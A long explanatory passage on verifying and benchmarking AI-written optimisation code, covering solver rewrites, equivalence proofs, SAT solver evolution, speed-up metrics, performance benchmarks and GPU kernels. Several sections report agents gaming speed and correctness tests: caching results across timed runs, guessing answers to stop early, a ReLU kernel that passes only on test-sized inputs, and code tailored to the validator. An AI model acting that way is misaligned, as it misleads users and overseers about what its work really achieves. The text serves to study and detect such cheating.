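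The same conflict arises whenever there are more settings than each combination contains. Yet Michailidis and colleagues report that the baseline accepted every answer from this version on the training, validation and test instances. Unless the published program differs from the one they ran, each of those instances probably had only as many settings as a combination contains, such as two settings tested in pairs. In that case, listing the combinations in order solves the whole problem, which would also explain the enormous speed-up.

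The program's second gap is that it skips the rule when there are fewer tests than combinations. Three tests can't cover four combinations, so the right answer is INFEASIBLE, but the program would return an arbitrary plan. Checking that plan against the baseline would expose the error.

A solvable instance can reveal that a rewrite is too strict only if the rewrite rules out all of that instance's solutions. The 32 instances for this problem evidently included no such case. A tester could add some by varying each size in the data separately, for example trying three settings and then four while keeping pairs.

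### Running the baseline alongside

Some systems deliberately remove solutions by adding streamliners, which are constraints that rule out many solutions in the hope that one of those left is easier to find. StreamLLM, an earlier system, asks a language model for streamliners and adds them to the otherwise unchanged baseline model. Michailidis and colleagues adapted it to select a single version per run, and the average speed-up was only 1.02. During training, 4.6% of trials wrongly reported infeasibility. Of the 102 versions that reached validation, 7 made the same error, and the system discarded them.

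StreamLLM's original design manages this risk by running three streamlined versions and the baseline at the same time and taking the first solution. If a streamlined version reports infeasibility, the others continue. Michailidis and colleagues estimate from the separate running times that this approach would have raised StreamLLM's average speed-up to 1.87. For their own best method, running the rewrite alongside the baseline would have raised it from 2.26 to 2.41.

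These estimates leave out start-up time and competition for memory. A race also uses two or four processor cores, while the baseline used one. CP-SAT can use extra cores itself, so a company with four free cores should compare the race with the baseline running on all four.

### Proving that two versions are equivalent

Tests can cover only some of the instances a program may meet. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal (2026), in *SOVER*, describe a system that instead tries to prove that two formulations have the same best answers. A language model first works out which variables in one correspond to which in the other. Let $F(x)$ mean that plan $x$ is feasible in the original and $c(x)$ be its cost there, and let $F'$ and $c'$ be the same for the rewrite. Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, then searches for a counterexample to either of these statements:

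$$
F(x) \leftrightarrow F'(x) \qquad \text{for every plan } x
$$

$$
c(x) \le c(y) \;\leftrightarrow\; c'(x) \le c'(y) \qquad \text{for all feasible plans } x \text{ and } y
$$

If Z3 proves that no counterexample exists, the two versions allow the same plans and rank them in the same order, so they have the same best plans.

In the shift problem, the version that forces D on fails the first test, because A, B and C form a valid plan only in the original. A rewrite that lists the price of D as 0.5 instead of 2 fails the second test, because it ranks the plan of A, B and D ahead of A, B and C, while the original ranks them the other way around. A rewrite that changes every price from dollars to cents passes both tests, although the optimal cost changes from 3 to 300.

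The system classified 2,173 of 2,178 pairs of linear formulations correctly. Among its five errors, it wrongly accepted two of the 729 pairs that were not equivalent. A sound proof cannot confirm a false claim, so the system had probably translated or matched those two pairs wrongly before Z3 began. The proof took 0.03 seconds on average, out of about seven seconds for the whole process, and the language model's matching took nearly all the rest.

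Each proof covers a fixed number of variables, so a result for six tasks does not extend to sixty. The test for identical plans is also stricter than a user needs. It would reject the symmetry-breaking rule that allows shift B only with A, and C only with B, because the rule excludes the valid plan of B, C and D. But the rule still allows the plan of A, B and D, which costs 4, the same as the excluded plan.

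FLARE, the system by Robbins and colleagues that found the five false constraints from EvoCut, handles both limits. Its proofs cover every possible set of data. It requires a way to convert each valid plan in one version into a valid plan in the other without changing how the plans rank by cost, but the plans need not be identical. Converting B, C and D into A, B and D satisfies this. But FLARE may reject a safe change. For example, a limit of three shifts leaves the best plan unaffected, but it removes the plan that buys all four at a cost of 5, and no remaining plan has that cost.

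Robbins and colleagues tested FLARE on 54 pairs of formulations, including 12 that were not valid rewrites, and it judged all 54 correctly. The common shortcut of comparing optimal objective values on one instance accepted 7 of those 12. FLARE took about seven minutes and $1.18 per pair. A complete run of 100 rewriting attempts in the experiment by Michailidis and colleagues cost between $0.12 and $0.17, so a proof could cost several times as much as finding the speed-up. A cheaper version of FLARE has a language model judge each pair by the same definition of a valid rewrite, without producing a proof. With Claude Opus 5, this version also got every pair right, at about five cents each.

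| Check | What it covers | Accepts safe symmetry breaking? | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing an answer in the baseline | One answer | Yes | Usually a small part of the solving time |
| SOVER | Every answer, for one problem size | No | 7 seconds |
| FLARE | Every answer, for all data | Yes, if it is safe for all data | 7 minutes and $1.18 |

FLARE handles only mixed-integer linear formulations, and SOVER was built for these and some nonlinear ones. Neither offers a ready-made check for a CP-SAT model with many global constraints, so most readers of this kind of code will still depend on tests.

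### When the solver itself is rewritten

Checking is easier if the language model rewrites a SAT solver but not the input formula, because a certificate for the answer then applies to the user's own problem. A faulty solver may still crash or run slowly, but a checker can reject each wrong answer.

Yu, Liang and colleagues relied on this in SATLUTION, a system in which AI agents repeatedly revised the code of a complete SAT solver (*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, 2025). The agents started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition. Each new version first had to compile and handle 115 simple formulas. It then ran on harder formulas with known answers, where a program tested each solution and an external checker examined each proof that no solution exists. Only versions that passed went on to a speed test on 400 formulas spread over 800 processors.

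Over 70 rounds, 11 versions crashed on some formulas, 4 failed the correctness checks and 9 were much slower. An earlier trial, which had no fixed rules about correctness and coding practice, produced 7 failures and 8 much slower versions in only 20 rounds. Some agents in that trial tried to save time by guessing that a formula had a solution and stopping early, a shortcut that would score well on a speed test but be caught by a proof checker. The team hid the competition's PAR-2 score from the agents until after round 33 to keep them from tailoring the code to it.

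The best version solved 347 formulas from the 2025 competition, compared with 334 for that year's winner. The team ran both programs under the same conditions on its own computers after the event. The winner's official total was 327, so some of its solved formulas depended on the hardware.

The following year, code written by AI won a prize in the competition itself. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* describes how agents wrote a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas, such as those from one kind of scheduling puzzle. A solver assembled from more than a hundred early versions won the SAT track in 2026. A different program, satsuma-iter+kissat, won the main track overall by solving 276 formulas, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) by SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe. This total is not comparable with the 347 because the formulas change every year. The rules in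 SAT Competition's *Output Format* require every program in the main track to produce a proof when it reports that a formula has no solution.

The checks caught a real error in one of the specialised solvers. It read the input in blocks of 64 kilobytes and lost any minus sign that fell exactly between two blocks, which reversed the meaning of that part of the formula. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to find this. The team noticed it only when the checker rejected an answer during runs on families the solvers were not written for. The checker also rejected six correct answers because of a bug in one of the proof tools, so a failed check is a reason to investigate before blaming the new code.

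Checking an answer can take longer than finding it. Without checking time, the specialised solvers scored 12 times better on average than the best general solver for each family. With checking time included, they scored about 5 times better. In one family, the specialised solver went from 917 times better to more than three times worse, because it had found a quick way to write proofs that took very long to check. If every answer needs a check, the reported time should include checking.

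### Measuring the speed-up

An average can hide how uneven the gains are. The table shows five of the ten methods in the experiment by Michailidis and colleagues, with 24 runs each. Their average is the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ speed-ups, so a doubling and a halving cancel out.

| Earlier attempts shown to the language model | Geometric mean | Median | Faster runs |
|---|---|---|---|
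| None | 1.99 | 1.75 | 14 |
| The fastest one | 1.69 | 1.01 | 12 |
| The five fastest | 1.74 | 1.44 | 17 |
| All | 1.55 | 1.04 | 14 |
| Up to five fast ones that do well on different instances | 2.26 | 1.48 | 16 |

With the second method, the typical run gained 1%, and a few large successes raised the average to 1.69. The last method leads because of the single covering array run with the speed-up of 250.7. If that run had only matched the baseline, the average would have been about 1.80, below the 1.99 for showing no earlier attempts. The median is therefore the better guide to what one more run is likely to achieve, although the average shows that repeated runs may occasionally find something much better.

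Running times on different instances are just as uneven. In one category of solver competition results published by CRIL, a French computing research centre, the leading solver took 0.51 seconds on the median instance it solved and 59.70 seconds on average. Halving the time on a typical instance would save about a quarter of a second, but slow instances account for almost all of the total time. A company that solves everything overnight should compare total times. If a person waits for each answer, the typical time may matter more.

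Time-outs can reverse the result. Suppose the limit is 300 seconds:

| Instance | Baseline | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 5 s |
| 2 | 20 s | 10 s |
| 3 | 40 s | 20 s |
| 4 | 200 s | Time-out |

The new version is exactly twice as fast on the three instances that both versions solve, and the median speed-up over all four is also 2. But the new version times out on the fourth instance, which PAR-2 counts as 600 seconds, so the totals are 270 seconds for the baseline and 635 for the new version. A report that measures speed-up only on instances both versions solve should therefore also give the number of instances the new version no longer solves.

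A fallback does not necessarily fix this. If the user stops the new version after 60 seconds and then starts the baseline, the fourth instance takes 260 seconds and the total is 295 seconds, which is worse than using the baseline alone. Running both at once reduces the total to 235 seconds but uses twice as many processors.

The penalty of twice the limit is only a convention. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), for solvers that handle weighted sums of yes-or-no variables, has adopted it. The competition also counts only final answers and limits the number of easy instances. However, participants in a meeting at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, concluded that no universal method guarantees a fair and robust comparison.

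Even the definition of "speed-up" needs checking. Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, calculate it as the difference between two PAR-2 scores divided by the larger one. A 30% speed-up therefore means that the score fell to 0.7 of its old value, or 1.43 as the usual ratio of old to new. They also used much shorter time limits during development than in the final test, which saves a lot of computing but cannot show whether a change helps on the slowest instances.

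Finally, the instances have to resemble those the program will run on. In one family from *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, the validation set included one formula whose variables had been renamed and parts reordered, and the training set contained none like it. The specialised solver scored about 10,000 times worse than the general one, but 14 times better when that formula was excluded.

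### How many errors cancel the gain

Suppose the baseline takes 60 seconds and the new version takes 54, a speed-up of 1.11, which is near the top of the range of medians that Wang and colleagues report. Whenever a check finds an error, the user runs the baseline as well. Let $b$ be the baseline's time, $r$ the new version's time, $c$ the time for checking and $e$ the share of runs with a detected error. The new version saves time on average only if

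$$
r + c + e\,b < b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e < 1 - \frac{r + c}{b}.
$$

If checking took no time, the limit would be $1 - 54/60$, or 10%. With two seconds of checking it falls to 6.7%, and with six seconds it falls to zero. A larger speed-up allows a much higher failure rate. If the new version takes 30 seconds and checking takes two, it can fail on almost 47% of runs and still save time.

The formula assumes that a failed run takes as long as a successful one. If the failures are time-outs after 180 seconds, each one takes 240 seconds including the rerun. If successful runs of the new version take 54 seconds and checking takes no time, the limit on the failure rate drops from 10% to about 3%.

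Writing and reviewing the new version also takes time. With one second of checking and errors on 2% of runs, the new version in the example saves 3.8 seconds per run, so it takes about 950 runs to make up for an hour of review. In simulations for *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, writing a specialised solver was the best choice for most families once there were more than 2,000 formulas to solve.

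Undetected errors cause no rerun, so this calculation omits them, and they have to be judged by the harm they do. If a minute of computing costs one cent, saving six seconds is worth a tenth of a cent. A wrong schedule that costs the company $100 would cancel the savings from 100,000 runs, so undetected errors would have to occur in fewer than one in 100,000 runs for the faster version to save money.

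Testing can hardly establish an error rate that low. If a program passes $n$ tests on randomly chosen instances without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. The experiment by Michailidis and colleagues used 16 tests for each problem, and passing all 16 would still allow an error rate of about 17%. Showing that errors are rarer than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without an error. A company in this position would need a proof that the rewrite is equivalent, or a much larger speed-up to justify the risk. Otherwise it should keep the 60-second baseline.

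## Applying the same choice to other generated code

A programmer who needs to multiply matrices or sort records can use a tested library or have a language model write code that may be faster. This choice is much like the one between a solver's native features and a hand-written search. Four habits from solver work also apply here, each under a condition.

| Habit | Condition | In the shift problem |
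|---|---|---|
| Delegate to a tested component | The component does the job, and the program calls it correctly | CP-SAT searches for the cheapest plan |
| Keep the model's part small | Something stops the model from editing the rest | The model writes only the variables, constraints and objective |
| Check results independently | Someone can say what a right answer is, and the model cannot alter the check | A separate program confirms that every task has cover and adds up the cost |
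| Keep a fallback | The old version still runs, and failures show before they do harm | The baseline takes over when the new version fails |

### Numerical code

*FOMTools* (Ranjan, Deza and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python package that follows all four habits. The package produces fast code for first-order methods, which solve an optimisation problem by repeating one quick step many times. The step is mostly multiplying matrices and moving out-of-range values back to their limits.

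The user writes the step in Python, and the package generates the fixed data, the matrix routines and the tests without a language model. A coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in the experiments, writes the loop that calls these routines in C or in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for graphics processors. To pass the first gate, the loop's outputs must match those of a slow reference version, within a small tolerance, on randomly chosen inputs.

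The agent then has up to five rounds to make the code faster, in which it may also rewrite the matrix routines. Before each check, the package restores the data and test files, so the agent cannot pass by changing them. The package keeps a new version only if it passes the check and runs faster than the best one so far. If a round fails, the package stops and delivers the best earlier version. On a computer without a graphics processor, the package can compile CUDA code but cannot test it by running it, so it lets the agent edit only the loop.

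Ranjan and colleagues tested the agent's code on investment portfolios of 200 to 3,000 assets, comparing it with code generated from OSQP, an established solver, running the same method. The agent's first versions were 1% to 17% slower than OSQP. After the speed-up rounds, the median version for each portfolio size was 2.5 to 6.2 times as fast. In one of the twelve runs, the agent used a division, which the rules for the target hardware forbid, and the package kept the slower version. The headline 162-fold speed-up is less informative because it compares compiled C with Python on a small problem.

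On a problem with 40,000 variables, the agent's CUDA programs also ran 3.3 and 4.6 times as fast as hand-written code that called cuSPARSE, NVIDIA's library for matrices that consist mostly of zeros. The library has to handle any such matrix, whereas the agent could arrange the work around a single one. The agent's best results therefore came from replacing tested routines, and the checks kept this safe. Optimising each CUDA program took a median of about five hours, so the approach suits code that will run very often.

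The checks still cover only a sample of inputs. In the same paper, an exact analysis of two methods found that the largest possible error was 1.9 to 3.0 times the 95th-percentile error on random inputs. That result is about the methods, not the generated code, but the checks could miss a coding mistake that affects only the same rare inputs.

### Speeding up existing software

Making a large existing program faster is a harder test of the four habits, because nobody has written down everything the program must do. Three benchmarks, GSO (102 tasks), SWE-Perf (140) and SWE-fficiency (498), use changes that experts made to popular Python projects. The agent receives the code from before the expert's change and tries to match the expert's speed-up without breaking any tests.

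Agents have improved quickly on GSO, where success means producing a correct program with at least 95% of the expert's speed-up. When Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *GSO*, the leading agents succeeded on under 5% of tasks. A later results page, Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, lists 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.2% for GPT-5.5, and both developers have since released stronger models.

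SWE-fficiency's scores are easy to misread. Let $s_i$ be the agent's speed-up on task $i$ divided by the expert's. The score for $N$ tasks is

$$
\frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(s_i,\, 0.001)} .
$$

Suppose an agent matches the expert on nine of ten tasks and fails on the tenth, where the expert made the program 1,000 times faster. The agent's score is 10/(9 + 1,000), or about 0.01. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* Claude Opus 4.6 beat the expert on 258 of the 498 tasks, but its official score was 0.16, which could be misread as a sixth of an expert's ability.

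Chen and colleagues also reran the experts' own changes three times on each of four types of cloud computer:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert's version faster every time | Met the benchmark's own rule every time | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% |

The typical improvement in SWE-Perf is too small to measure reliably, so a ranking based on it is not very informative. The other two benchmarks have large typical gains, but some of the experts' changes still made the program slower on at least one run. A user should therefore time a rewrite on the type of machine that will run it.

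Broken programs are common enough to need a check. In *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 working in OpenHands, a standard coding agent, failed the correctness tests on 12% of GSO tasks and 18% of a 100-task sample from SWE-fficiency. The researchers then gave the model up to five attempts and varied the information it received between them. A profiler shows where a program spends its time. "Matched the expert" excludes solutions that a detector flagged as cheating.

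| Feedback between attempts | GSO: failed tests | GSO: matched the expert | SWE-fficiency: failed tests | SWE-fficiency: matched the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 9% | 29% | 20% | 46% |
| Timing and tests | 4% | 21% | 7% | 46% |
| Timing and profiler | 5% | 34% | 17% | 57% |
| All three | 4% | 39% | 10% | 74% |

Giving the model test results reduced the number of broken programs but did not make the others faster, and on GSO fewer programs matched the expert. Perhaps the model attempted fewer risky changes. Adding the profiler's output helped it identify which changes were worth the risk.

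Newer agents do well when they can test their work. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs. The agents could run a public test of correctness and speed as often as they liked, but a private test with other inputs decided the result. Of 512 attempts, 472 were correct, and the 40 failures included three attempts that the provider's safety system stopped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cut running time by 67% on average, and all 32 of its programs were correct and at least 1.25 times as fast as the originals.

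Build and run settings, such as compiler options, are the closest equivalent here to a solver's native features because they leave the source code alone. With its source code unchanged, one version of GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, ran at 0.29 to 2.12 times its original speed depending on these settings. Yet in an earlier set of 476 runs by five agents, only 40 final programs included any compiler or build tuning. This tuning is easy to ask for first, although some compiler options change how a program rounds numbers.

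Liu and colleagues also found that one code change sped up another program by a factor of 1.01 by itself and 6.4 once a second change was in place. A process that, like FOMTools, keeps only changes that bring an immediate gain could discard the first change.

Outside benchmarks, people may not see any evidence of testing. According to figures in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 45.7% of 324 speed-ups proposed by agents mentioned some form of validation, compared with 63.6% of 83 proposed by people.

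### Speed tests that reward cheating

An agent that can see its speed score may improve the score without improving the program. Suppose a test runs the same ten-second calculation ten times and reports the average. If the program saves its first answer and returns it nine more times, the average falls to about one second. The test shows a tenfold speed-up, but a user who runs the calculation once still waits ten seconds.

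This happened repeatedly in Deng and colleagues' experiment. When the agent's only feedback was its average time on the SWE-fficiency sample, 18 of its 100 solutions matched the expert's speed by cheating, and 14 of those saved results or kept other information between runs. The researchers then timed only the first run, and the number of cheats fell to 3.

Correctness tests do not catch such tricks, because the saved answer is right. Shetty and Jain (2025) used GPT-5 to review solutions to GSO tasks, deciding each case by majority vote. On average, GPT-5 classed 30% of attempts as cheating, and 18% of attempts both cheated and passed the tests. Some solutions saved earlier results, and others removed features or tailored the code to the test data. The percentages depend on GPT-5's judgement, though Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the flagged cases by hand while tuning the system.

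Sometimes it's hard to say what counts as cheating. In one case from *PERFOPT-Bench*, by Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), an agent studied how the validation program ran its code and rewrote the code to suit that program. Engineers do something similar when they tune a program for the data a company has. Cui and colleagues suggest replacing the test data with equivalent data. If the gain disappears, the agent had optimised for the test, which might be acceptable for a company whose data never change.

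### GPU kernels

A kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), for example to multiply two matrices. AI systems spend most of their computing time in kernels, so faster kernels can save a lot of money. Chip makers supply tuned kernels in libraries such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS. PyTorch, the most common machine-learning framework, calls these libraries automatically.

Language models can appear to beat PyTorch when they have only found one of its settings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, tested seven models on a well-known set of 250 kernel problems. The original benchmark times PyTorch at full 32-bit precision. Recent NVIDIA chips also have a mode called TF32, which rounds the inputs of matrix multiplications slightly and can be several times faster. A generated kernel that does nothing except call cuBLAS in this mode looks like a large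 improvement, but any PyTorch user can have the same gain with one line:

```python
torch.set_float32_matmul_precision('high')
```

With this line in the baseline and stricter correctness tests, the average speed-up from GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. On average, then, one native setting did better than GPT-5.5's custom kernels. The researchers kept the fastest correct kernel of five, but the models wrote each one without feedback, so an agent that could test and revise its work might do better.

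An average below 1 does not make the kernels useless. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 52% of the problems with a single operation and 65% of those with a short sequence of operations. A developer can time both versions of each operation and keep the faster, which can only help, as long as the kernel is correct and fits in memory. (Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% needed more memory than PyTorch.)

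The stricter tests also exposed kernels that depended on the test data. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The original tests used only numbers between 0 and 1, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the size used in the tests. The kernel passed with a speed-up of 374×. Reversing the sign of the test data made it fail.

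Production kernels are harder to beat. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 30 operations from the computers that run AI models at Alibaba. On the typical operation, none of the models wrote a kernel faster than the existing one. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, with 0.99 times the existing kernel's speed. The team also built a specialised agent with a profiler and a library of optimisation advice, and its kernels were faster than the production kernels on two operations. Of the 683 failures in the main test, 257 were silent, meaning the kernel ran and returned wrong numbers in the right format.

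Many of the correct answers in that test also came from library calls. Qwen3.7-Max was correct 85% of the time, but its programs spent only 44% of their GPU time in kernels written in the required language. Yang and colleagues treat this as a shortcut, because they wanted to measure whether models can write kernels. Other benchmarks draw the line in different places:

- *CANN Bench* (2026) treats handing the work to an existing library kernel as cheating but allows low-level building blocks.
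- *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) accepts programs built on cuBLAS and similar libraries.
- *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), which describes training and not a benchmark, lists calling the standard operation as one of six kinds of cheating.

These rules make sense for measuring or teaching a skill, but they conflict with what most users want. Someone who needs a matrix product should normally call cuBLAS. A model that was penalized in training for calling libraries may be more inclined to write its own kernel, although nobody seems to have measured this. Users can easily state in the prompt that library calls are welcome.

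KernelPro, the system in *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), takes a middle course by letting an agent build new kernels from the source code of CUTLASS, NVIDIA's collection of kernel components. The agent can then combine several operations in one kernel while reusing the hardest parts, which NVIDIA's engineers have already written.

Whichever approach a developer chooses, the final test should run in the complete application. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) points out that tests of a single kernel cannot fully show how correct or fast it will be inside a larger system.

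### What libraries cost

A tested library can still contain bugs. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (2026) cites a 2024 report that a function in FlashInfer, a library for running language models, occasionally returned invalid token IDs, the numbers that represent pieces of text. Such a bug may last for months before a user finds and reports it.

A program can also misuse a sound library. *SOL-ExecBench* describes a program that recorded a sequence of GPU operations once to replay it quickly, but did not tell one component which queue of work the recording covered. The component did its calculation during the recording, and the result passed the correctness check. The replays then did nothing and took almost no time. The benchmark classes this as an exploit, but a programmer could easily do it by accident.

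Language models learn from old code, so they may also use an outdated version of a library's interface. If the library has removed a function, the program stops with an error, which the model can usually fix. If the function still exists but its defaults have changed, the program may run but give different results.

Sometimes a model invents the name of a library that doesn't exist. Installing it normally fails and does no harm. But public indexes such as Python's PyPI let anyone publish a package under an unused name. An attacker who notices that models often invent the same name can register it, fill the package with malicious code, and wait for someone to install it on a model's instructions. Once the attacker has published the package, checking that it exists no longer protects the user.

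Real packages bring their own security holes and those of every package they depend on. They can also become unavailable. When Chen and colleagues reran the experts' changes, two SWE-Perf tasks failed because packages were missing from the test environment.

The simplest precaution is to let the model use only packages the project already contains, at fixed versions, and to have a person approve any addition. Someone then has to update the packages when their maintainers fix a security hole. Writing a ten-line function may be less trouble than adding a dependency.

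### Proving that a rewrite is equivalent

When a rewrite replaces library code or an earlier version, a proof can cover inputs that tests would miss. Translation validation, a method from compiler research, checks one particular rewrite, so nobody has to trust the program or model that produced it. A tool turns both versions into logical formulas and has a solver search for a case in which they differ, as SOVER does for optimisation models.

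A textbook rewrite from Gong, Voskanyan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models for Code Optimization*, shows what such a proof has to settle. Both versions add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$:

```python
total = 0                      # original
for i in range(1, n + 1):
    total += i

total = n * (n + 1) // 2       # faster version
```

The proof tracks the total after each pass through the loop. Before the first pass it is 0, which equals $0 \cdot 1/2$. If it equals $i(i+1)/2$ after pass $i$, the next pass adds $i+1$ and gives

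$$
\frac{i(i+1)}{2} + (i+1) = \frac{(i+1)(i+2)}{2},
$$

which is the same formula for $i+1$. The two versions therefore agree for every $n$ from 0 upwards. They do not agree for every whole number, however. At $n = -2$ the loop never runs and the total is 0, while the formula gives 1. A solver would find this counterexample quickly, and someone would then have to decide whether $n$ can ever be negative.

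The language also matters. In C, an ordinary integer usually cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. At $n = 50{,}000$, the loop's answer of 1,250,025,000 fits, but the formula first computes $50{,}000 \times 50{,}001 = 2{,}500{,}050{,}000$, which is too large.

The same kind of argument covers a rewrite that an agent made in the FOMTools experiments. One of the methods looks at its last two guesses, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and moves a little further in the same direction. A number $g$ sets how much further. The calculation multiplied a large fixed matrix $A$ by a list of numbers three times, and the agent reduced this to one:

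$$
A s_1 + g A s_1 - g A s_0 \;=\; A\bigl(s_1 + g(s_1 - s_0)\bigr).
$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the left-hand side, so the two are equal for every matrix and every pair of guesses. The rewrite cut the data the program had to move in each step from about 125 to 52 megabytes.

This proves the formula, but the C code could still read the wrong entry of the matrix. The computer also rounds after each operation, so the two versions usually differ in the last few digits. A test for identical output would reject the rewrite, so FOMTools compares results within a tolerance. Numerical code benefits from both a proof of the algebra and a test of the program.

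### Where the comparison with solvers weakens

A constraint model fully specifies what counts as an answer, but most software has no such specification. The nearest substitute is the old program, whose output for a given input can be used as the expected output of the new one. But the old program also contains mistakes and accidental behaviour, such as the order in which it lists equal items, and other programs may rely on them. Tests are also an incomplete specification, because they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

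Checking other generated code also takes longer. Confirming that a plan covers every task is quick, but for most functions the only way to check an output is to run the old version as well, so the faster version saves no time. A team can do this during testing or for a small sample of daily runs, but not on every run.

Some functions are exceptions because their answers are easy to check. To check that $C$ is the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$, a program can pick a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications, whereas computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion. If $C$ is wrong, each random list reveals the error at least half the time, so ten lists miss it less than once in a thousand cases. With rounded numbers, the comparison needs a tolerance, and very small errors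 can slip through. A program can just as easily check that a sorted list is in order and still contains the same items. These functions are good candidates for a custom rewrite, because the program can check every answer and call the library when one fails.

A fallback also gives less protection in much other software, which acts as it runs. A solver returns a plan, so there is time to check it and run the baseline instead before anyone acts on it. If a faster payment program charges a customer twice, running the old version afterwards would add a third charge.
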